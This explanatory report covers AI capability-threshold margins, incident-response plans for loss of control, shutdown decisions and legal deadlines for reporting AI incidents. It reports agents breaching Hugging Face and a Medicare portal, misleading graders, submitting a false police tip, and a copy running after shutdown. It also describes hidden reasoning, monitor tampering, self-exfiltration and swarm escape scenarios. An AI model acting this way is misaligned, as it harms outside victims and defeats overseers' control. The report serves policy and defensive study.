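METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. If tests are six months apart, task length grows 2.8-fold between them at the slower rate and about fourfold at the faster one.

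The developer also needs time to prepare safeguards. In the worst case a model is just below the trigger at one test. The developer discovers that it has passed the trigger T months later, and needs another P months for the safeguards. For these to be ready in time, the trigger must lie below the dangerous level by a factor of at least

margin = 2^((T + P)/D).

| Time between tests | Time to prepare safeguards | Margin, doubling every 4 months | Margin, doubling every 89 days |
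|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None: ready beforehand | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.0 | 17 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The time condition for earthquakes and floods also applies here, on a longer scale. The interval between tests is the longest that detection can take, and the action is preparing safeguards. Saving a month on either reduces the margin by the same factor. With a margin of 8, a developer would have to start preparing when a model could handle tasks an eighth as long as the dangerous ones. Many models would reach that threshold but not need the safeguards for some time, which is a good reason to shorten the preparation first.

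The calculation makes several assumptions that could fail:

- The dangerous ability grows at the same steady rate as the measured one. If the doubling time fell from four months to two just after a test, six months would bring eightfold growth instead of 2.8.
- The test shows the model's full ability. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound, because users later find better tools and prompts. If the true figure is one and a half times the measured one, a margin of 4.8 becomes 7.1.
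- Growth is gradual inside the company. In practice a new training run can bring several months' improvement at once, so a developer should test during the run as well as by the calendar.
- The developer knows where the danger begins. Nobody has yet established that a particular task length marks the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Still, the calculation makes OpenAI's experience with Astra less surprising. Six months passed between its first High model and its warning about Critical, long enough for ability to grow three- or fourfold on METR's measure. If the two thresholds are no further apart than that, a developer that reaches High has about six months to prepare for Critical if it starts immediately.

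### Tests and margins at three developers

Developers used to set numerical test intervals, mostly based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for them after every fourfold increase and every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer between the warning level and the dangerous one. The buffer was larger than the growth between tests, as the calculation requires, but it left only 1.5-fold further growth in effective compute for preparing safeguards.

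Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Its early-warning tests are designed to set off an alert when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for one level of hacking ability. The company judged that the model hadn't reached that level but that a successor might within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. The other two developers' triggers don't account for the time between tests as directly.

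| Developer | When it tests | Early warning | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Before releases and major internal uses that might cross a threshold; earlier if it forecasts severe risk | Starts on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross; no fixed margin | Halts development at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic (2024, changed in 2026) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Assumes stronger safeguards are needed if it can't rule out the danger | Until February 2026, a pause; since then, only under certain conditions |
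| Google DeepMind (2024) | After a sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training | Alert level set below the dangerous level | Holds development or release, or adds other precautions |

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no fixed interval for testing and ties most tests to deployment. That suits models at the High level, where the main danger comes from customers, but a model at the Critical level is supposed to have safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, also objected that the framework didn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

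OpenAI has since proposed earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published that November, goes further and proposes capability thresholds shared by all developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests, and wants the main requirement at the first threshold to be that people can monitor the model.

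Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It made the change in version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

If a developer reliably pauses ability growth while it builds safeguards, the margin only has to cover the growth between tests. With tests every six months, three months of preparation and a four-month doubling time, a pause lowers the required margin from a factor of 4.8 to a factor of 2.8. A developer that no longer promises to pause should therefore set its triggers lower or prepare its safeguards earlier.

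The argument for Anthropic's change is that one company's pause doesn't stop the others, and may leave the most careless of them in the lead. For a similar reason, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI must say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk. OpenAI's exception is better designed for an emergency because it keeps a minimum standard in place. Anthropic's new condition is also hard to apply quickly, since a company rarely knows exactly how far ahead it is.

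Anthropic has still slowed down since dropping the promise. In November 2026 it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks, so the delay provides a modest but useful amount of extra time. Amodei also called for a law requiring developers to assess the risks before they start training a frontier model. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so such an assessment would have to rely on a forecast and a margin.

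## Response plans written for AI incidents

Capability thresholds help a developer prepare for a dangerous model. Once an agent has left its permitted environment, staff need a different plan for stopping the agent, warning the people it has harmed and deciding when to start again. Governments and researchers have written several such plans since 2024, based on very different assumptions about how much warning there will be. In all of them, the hardest decision is when to switch off a system that other people depend on.

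### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train or test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance covers agents that developers are testing now. Its title refers to "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

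According to the National Law Review's summary of the definitions, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep people in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A control near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

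In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a computer system. The harm need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

Defining near misses is useful because they often precede incidents. OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That was at least a near miss under these definitions.

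| Stage | Practices | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to stop them quickly; assess risks before each start; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Watch the model, its supporting software, the computers and the network; plant decoys; keep agents away from the logs |
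| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence; 6. Stop the unwanted activity | Save the model and its logs; shut down the agents involved; cancel credentials they reached |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuild from clean copies; check that every control works; record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Warn everyone whose systems the agents compromised; share timelines and lessons |

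The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it may also suit companies that use such agents. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review overlooks some earlier work when it calls the guidance the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. Six agencies from five countries had published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* in May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

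Few of the methods are new to security engineers. The main difference is the assumption that agents will often find and exploit whatever mistakes their operators have made, which is reasonable after July 2026. The guidance also calls for "training-safe recovery" when an incident happens during training. If a developer penalises a model for writing about a break-in, for example, the model may learn to leave the break-in out of its written reasoning and attempt it anyway, which would make the next incident harder to detect.

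### The first hour, day and week

The practices follow the stages of an incident. The National Law Review's summary gives no time limit for any of them, so a developer has to set its own. The table lists the practices in a plausible order for responding to an agent that touches a decoy credential at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

| Period | What an organisation following the guidance would do | What it must settle for itself |
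|---|---|---|
| First hour | Software shuts down the affected runs and pauses similar agents; staff save logs and begin cancelling credentials | How soon somebody must respond; which agents count as similar; who may stop everything else |
| First day | People verify the key facts and check for other agents involved; staff warn affected organisations and make any reports the law requires | How certain the facts must be before a warning goes out; who sends it |
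| First week | Staff rebuild systems, fix the flaws, test the controls and replay the incident; senior leaders decide whether to restart | How much remaining risk is acceptable; who can overrule the leaders |

The guidance calls for automatic shutdown of the affected runs, so the first hour depends least on people. It also calls for shutdown policies that cover monitors failing or an agent tampering with them. A developer that can no longer monitor its agents should stop them even without signs of misbehaviour, much as a nuclear station declares an emergency when its control room loses important readings.

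Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, because ending a program may erase what it held in memory. Pausing the agent and copying its state would avoid this, but that takes longer, and the agent may have started other programs that keep running. Cutting the network connection first is safer, because the agent then can't reach anyone else while staff copy what they need.

Under the guidance, people should verify the key facts during the first day and cross-check them with AI models from outside the family involved in the incident, because a related model might share the faults of the one under investigation. This checking shouldn't delay the first warning to a victim, who can change a password on suspicion alone and easily change it back later.

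Responsibility is clearest for restarts, which require senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk. This requirement addresses OpenAI's mistake of resuming its tests too soon in early July. The replay test alone would not have been enough, because it would have tried only the route that engineers had already closed, and the agents soon found another. The practice also includes checking every monitor, network restriction and shutdown mechanism before the restart, which is more useful.

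OpenAI's own rule after July sets one half-hour limit for raising an alert and another for explaining it, so it is more specific about the first hour than the federal guidance is. Any developer could add similar limits to the ten practices. The agencies may have left them out because a suitable limit varies with the system, but a requirement to choose a limit and test it would have suited every organisation.

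### Victims and attackers' instructions

The main published criticism is TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is over 80, but that is his own tally. None of the organisations he lists as victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit, so the guidance isn't written for them.

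Victims often can't detect these incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. A victim with that policy would have had six days left to save the evidence in the first case and none in the second.

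The critic also objects to the word "uninstructed". Attackers can hide commands in a web page or an email that an agent reads, a method called prompt injection. They can also tamper with a model so that it obeys a secret signal. The guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed, so they fall outside its definition of a control incident, even though the victim suffers the same damage no matter who gave the instructions.

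The guidance already answers part of the criticism. It tells developers to notify every organisation whose systems their agents compromised, including those the agents only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. NIST also plans separate documents on attacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and the joint guidance of May 2026 already addresses organisations that adopt agents. The criticism about attackers' instructions is therefore mostly about the order in which the documents appear. The criticism about victims is stronger, because a company that has never used an agent may not think to read guidance on agents.

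Classifying incidents by cause is useful for analysis but difficult during a response. When an AI agent attempts an attack, responders won't know at first whether the idea originated with the agent or came from a web page it read, and finding out may take days. Staff should therefore take the same first steps in both cases and classify the incident later.

Some tests don't fit either category. SC Media describes one in which a model was told to attack a fictional target, inside an environment that should have been isolated but was connected to the internet. The target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. One could call the action instructed, since the operator had told the model to attack a site of that name, or a breach of the implicit rule against attacking real companies. A developer that counts such cases only as instructed actions will miss incidents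 that hurt outsiders.

### How much warning each plan assumes

The American guidance assumes that a monitor will raise an alert when an agent crosses a boundary, and that software can act on the alert immediately. Other plans make different assumptions.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND, expect warning signs that people may fail to recognise. They identify three gaps:

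- **Detection.** Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or what the best warning signs are. Developers rely on tests before release, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in a test.
- **Escalation.** No clear threshold establishes when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and other ordinary defences may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

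The first two gaps slow detection and decision-making, and the third shortens the time available. The October guidance partly closes the first gap by giving the industry a common definition. It also recommends that organisations score the severity of incidents, but a company's score doesn't determine when a government should treat an incident as a national emergency.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for catastrophes. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Extremely costly cases need a response plan. When regaining control is impossible, no response would work, so the only useful effort comes earlier, in making it possible to regain control, even if doing so is extremely costly. The same reasoning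 applies to buildings in an earthquake's blind zone, where warnings arrive too late. His proposals include fitting autonomous machines with hardware that accepts only commands carrying a valid cryptographic authorisation, and giving people physical switches that can shut down power plants quickly.

He then divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial losses of control. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast for people or become too deeply embedded to remove. An automatic circuit breaker, like a trading halt, can separate the systems, and operators can reset it soon afterwards. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials then take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is over. The time available to act can vary widely between his scenarios.

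| Scenario | What happens | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade event | A failure spreads among loosely connected AI systems, as in a flash crash | Less than people need to intervene |
| Slow capture | Organisations come to depend on AI and lose the skills to manage without it | Years |
| Self-exfiltration window | A capable system has escaped but hasn't yet set up backup copies | A short period in which it is still vulnerable |
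| Swarm | Many simple agents copy themselves across cloud services and home devices | Little hope of removing them all once they have spread |

Distinguishing accidental from adversarial cases helps when designing controls, but responders may not know which kind they face. The agents at Hugging Face cooperated, evaded restrictions and attacked an outside company, yet they were looking for test answers, not trying to escape human control permanently. A quick automatic reset would have suited an accident but would have been a serious mistake against agents still looking for a way out. Stopping automatically and restarting only after verification, as the American guidance recommends, works in both cases.

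The line between "extremely costly" and "impossible" is also hard to see before an event. A government could avoid planning for a case it might have managed by calling it "impossible". Gruetzemacher's remedies are worth having wherever the line falls, because physical switches also help in ordinary accidents and cyberattacks. But his framework is conceptual, and he doesn't test it against an incident.

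China has taken a third approach by adding AI to its existing system for all types of disasters. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early warnings, response, and rebuilding. A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

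A separate early-warning phase suits threats that develop gradually, such as a flood moving down a large river or a dangerous AI capability that grows from one test to the next. Zhang and colleagues want developers to use that phase to test models regularly against capability thresholds, with safeguards agreed beforehand. In a fast incident, monitoring and response would have to happen at almost the same time, and there would be time to make decisions only in the first phase.

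China's emergency system already has clear responsibilities and can mobilise resources quickly, so it can respond to AI incidents without a new chain of command. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current Chinese measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that much technical work remains. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Inclusion in the national plan gives officials a reason to prepare for an AI emergency, but engineers still need instructions for the first ten minutes of one.

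### Shutting down on uncertain evidence

Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time. Shutting down a cloud region by mistake could stop hospitals, payments and deliveries. A simple rule shows why the second decision needs better evidence. Stopping is worthwhile if

p > C / (e × H),

where p is the probability that the threat is real, C is the cost of stopping, H is the harm a real threat would do, and e is the share of that harm that stopping would prevent. The figures below are invented to show how the rule behaves.

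| Decision | Cost of stopping | Harm if the threat is real | Share prevented | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test | $10,000 | $10 million | 50% | 0.2% |
| Close a cloud region | $100 million | $1 billion | 50% | 20% |
| Close the region when most copies run elsewhere | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | 100% |
| Cut a country's power | $500 billion | $2 trillion | 50% | 50% |

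In the third row, closing the region would not be worthwhile even if everyone were certain of the threat. The rule's weakness is that it depends on an estimate of harm. Someone who believes that a threat could end civilisation can justify almost any shutdown even if the threat is very unlikely, while someone who thinks this absurd will reject every shutdown. Officials are unlikely to settle that dispute during an incident, so they need to agree beforehand on what evidence would justify each step.

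The largest shutdowns could do more damage than most disasters. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts computing, networks or robots more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, and he expects it to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. As with the evacuation of hospitals near Fukushima, the response might kill people who would have survived the original danger. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power. These reduce the harm from a shutdown, and he argues that leaders will be more willing to order one if they know the country can withstand it.

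Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary. An organisation can also easily suspend too little. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Cancelling the agent's credentials everywhere would be more effective than isolating one computer and less damaging than closing a network, but it requires a current list of every credential the agent holds.

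**Authority** is easiest to arrange for small steps. In a December 2025 draft, NIST asks organisations to define the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With those conditions written down, the person on duty can act without waiting for an executive. Without them, a response may resemble the hypothetical cyberattack in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, in which an analyst detects the intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the stolen account, while the manager of the affected service wants to know more about the consequences.

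A developer has authority only over its own systems. Cloud companies own many of the data centres, telephone and cable companies own the networks, and hospitals decide what to disconnect inside their own buildings. The October guidance doesn't change this. Gruetzemacher proposes giving national regulators the power to order emergency shutdowns across industries, with each more severe step needing approval at a higher level. Class 2 would require approval from the highest political authority and very strong evidence.

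That order protects the public from a rash decision, but it means the most urgent case gets the slowest approval. Gruetzemacher recognises that strong evidence may not arrive quickly, and that a loss of control may have cut off the people who could order a shutdown. He suggests that a drastic shutdown might then need to happen by default. This would be very dangerous, because an ordinary communications failure could look like the loss of a government, and an attacker could fake such a loss. The case for automatic shutdown is much stronger for a single test or data centre, where a mistake is easy to reverse.

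He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect if anyone interferes with them. This is right for an agent in a test, but an AI system that runs part of a hospital or power grid first needs a safe way to hand over to people, and staff who still know how to do the work.

Companies can't recall **open-weight models**. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, but if it has published the weights, removing the download page doesn't affect existing copies. Users can pass those copies on or strip out the safeguards, and Somani and colleagues note that such access and changes can also escape monitoring. If a dangerous flaw turns up a month after release, responders can only shut down particular computers or protect the likely targets.

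Most of the response to an open-weight model has to happen before release. Afterwards, a government could outlaw running the model, and large cloud companies would probably comply, but a criminal with suitable hardware would not. A stolen model creates the same difficulty, which is why the October guidance tells developers to pay special attention to any way an agent could copy weights.

Stopping an agent may not remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials reconnect a network before eliminating the threat, they will face the same emergency again. He imagines an AI system that hides pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, with a small program to reassemble them once the news reports that the emergency is over. This would need a great deal of stolen access, and the system would probably run very slowly. In a real but more ordinary case, OpenAI found another copy of its research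 model running six days after the company believed it had stopped everything.

### What the exercises tested

CISA's first exercise on AI incidents brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, it concerned events that endanger an AI system, the systems connected to it or the information they hold, seriously enough to need intervention. The organisers wanted to assess the participants' procedures and find better ways to share information. The exercise was reasonable practice for a cyberattack involving AI, but it put less weight on harm caused by an AI agent itself.

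RAND has run higher-level discussions in its Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series, in which participants act as the senior members of the US National Security Council. Each group gets a scenario that combines an immediate national crisis with a sign of where AI is heading, and has to recommend a response. These exercises test policy judgement, but they can't show whether anyone could carry out the recommendation in time.

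RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis and spent time arguing over what kind of event it was before they dealt with it. The teachers at Okawa lost time in a similar way, although they knew that a tsunami warning was in force. Participants also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

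Such exercises probably understate the difficulty of responding to a real incident. Participants know that a crisis is coming, they are awake, and the people they need are in the room. FedScoop's article recommends recording how long each decision takes, whether containment stopped the attacker and what happened to the service. A developer could also have staff stop a harmless agent on a real system at an unannounced hour. This would measure response time directly and show whether the shutdown mechanism reaches every copy of the agent.

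### Warning other countries

Agents can cross a border faster than diplomats can arrange a call. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when an incident needs international escalation, and tests them on real AI incidents. Agreed criteria would avoid some of the debate that RAND observed. But the criteria have to rely on facts available early, because a government that waits for a full investigation will usually report the incident after the damage is done.

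Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests using existing international bodies to respond to AI incidents, because they can activate their own crisis protocols without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write protocols for cross-border incidents.

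After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

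A channel like this could prevent a misunderstanding that neither country's internal plans address. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion without knowing who was responsible. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power utility in the same way, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. A prompt message explaining that the agents had escaped from a test, and including the addresses they were using and a way to block them, could help stop the attack and any retaliation. But this would require the sender to admit a serious failure before understanding it and the receiver to believe a rival's account.

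The September announcements don't show that the channel works. Better evidence would come from sending a test message without notice, at night in the receiving country, and measuring how long someone with authority to act took to reply.

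## Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. These range from 24 hours to 15 days, whereas an American nuclear station has 15 minutes to notify its state and county. The AI deadlines start only when somebody knows about the incident, and in 2026 developers often took months to find out what their agents had done. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September that one of its models had broken into a health data portal on 18 June. None of the four main sets of rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the break-in earlier.

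### Four sets of rules

California's law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting section covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). These include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

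New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version shares some key definitions with California's law but has a much shorter reporting deadline. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the wording of that deadline.

The EU has two sets of rules. Article 73 of its AI Act (European Commission, *Article 73*) applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps to run medical devices or select job applicants. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), so there will probably be few reports under Article 73 before then. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) covers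 the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Rules | What counts as an incident | Who receives the report | Deadline, and what starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovering the incident; 24 hours from discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
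| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it; 24 hours in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, involving a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | From when the system's provider or user becomes aware: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
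| EU code of practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | From when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |

How a law defines the start of the deadline can matter as much as the number of days. A developer in California could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the 72 hours can also start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible, with an outer limit of 15 days.

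All four AI deadlines still depend on a person knowing about the incident. A log entry that records an agent running commands on a stranger's server doesn't start any of them, whereas a nuclear station's time limit starts with an instrument reading.

### How long developers took in 2026

A victim waits for the developer to discover the incident and then to disclose it. The table shows these two delays separately where the dates allow.

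| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed | Time to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | At most 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to the police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | July | 30 July, to the public | At least two months for the earliest | Less than a month |
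| Google breach | May | | September | About four months in total | |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When the figures were hard to find, the model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of old training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion.

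The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice. With both in Australian time, the gap was just under 83 days.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, also took time to react. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on Guardian reporting.

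Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented sighting through a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders while it was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

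Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) quotes the Philadelphia police calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic finished its technical checks, but the police say they heard on 7 October and met the company the next day.

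The other two cases are harder to divide. The breaches at three organisations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic found them in a review of test records that it began in July, so the earliest went unnoticed for at least two months. The Google figure comes from the TechRadar article that criticised the American guidance on behalf of victims. The figure measures the time until Google confirmed the breach, but Google may have discovered it or privately told the victim earlier.

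Notice can be much faster. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it found the stolen credentials.

### The Medicare breach under each law

**SB 53** was in force in June 2026, but it probably didn't require a report. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing published suggests that the model deceived OpenAI. The law probably wouldn't require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion either, unless California treated the agents' attempts to mislead automatic graders as deception that raised catastrophic risk.

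**The RAISE Act** was not yet in force, and with definitions close to California's it would probably give the same answer.

Article 73 would not have applied either, because OpenAI's model was an internal experiment, not a high-risk system on the European market, and the breach happened in Australia.

**The EU code** comes closest, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could still argue that the code didn't cover an experimental model it never meant to release, or that a breach exposing no personal records wasn't serious.

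Suppose, though, that each set of rules had covered the breach, and that its deadline ran from 12 August.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach | Days before OpenAI's actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice on discovery | 12 August | 55 | 29 |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 58 | 26 |
| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 60 | 24 |
| California or Article 73, 15 days | 27 August | 70 | 14 |

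Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 3 would bring the report forward from day 70 to day 58. If OpenAI had discovered the breach within a week, even the 15-day deadline would have required a report by day 22.

None of these reports would have gone to Services Australia. California's attorney general and its emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include victims or foreign governments. The public can also report incidents to the emergency office, but victims can do so only if they notice the incident.

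US officials said on 9 October 2026 that AI companies must notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents" and that this was "not optional" (Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026)). But "immediately" does not set a deadline in days, and a week later three federal agencies listed notifying victims as a voluntary practice, which a company could cite to justify a delay.

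### Making developers look sooner

A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident can discourage it from looking for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these incidents by choosing to review old records. A competitor that never checked its logs would not have to report anything and might appear safer. The Okawa ruling gave school principals a similar incentive not to ask about risks.

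Starting the deadline at the incident itself would be too harsh, since a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and no staff could read that many. A more workable rule would require automatic monitoring of any agent with internet access, and a review of its records within a fixed period after each test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff, so a deadline measured in days seems realistic for similar behaviour. It would work less well for behaviour the monitoring isn't designed to detect.

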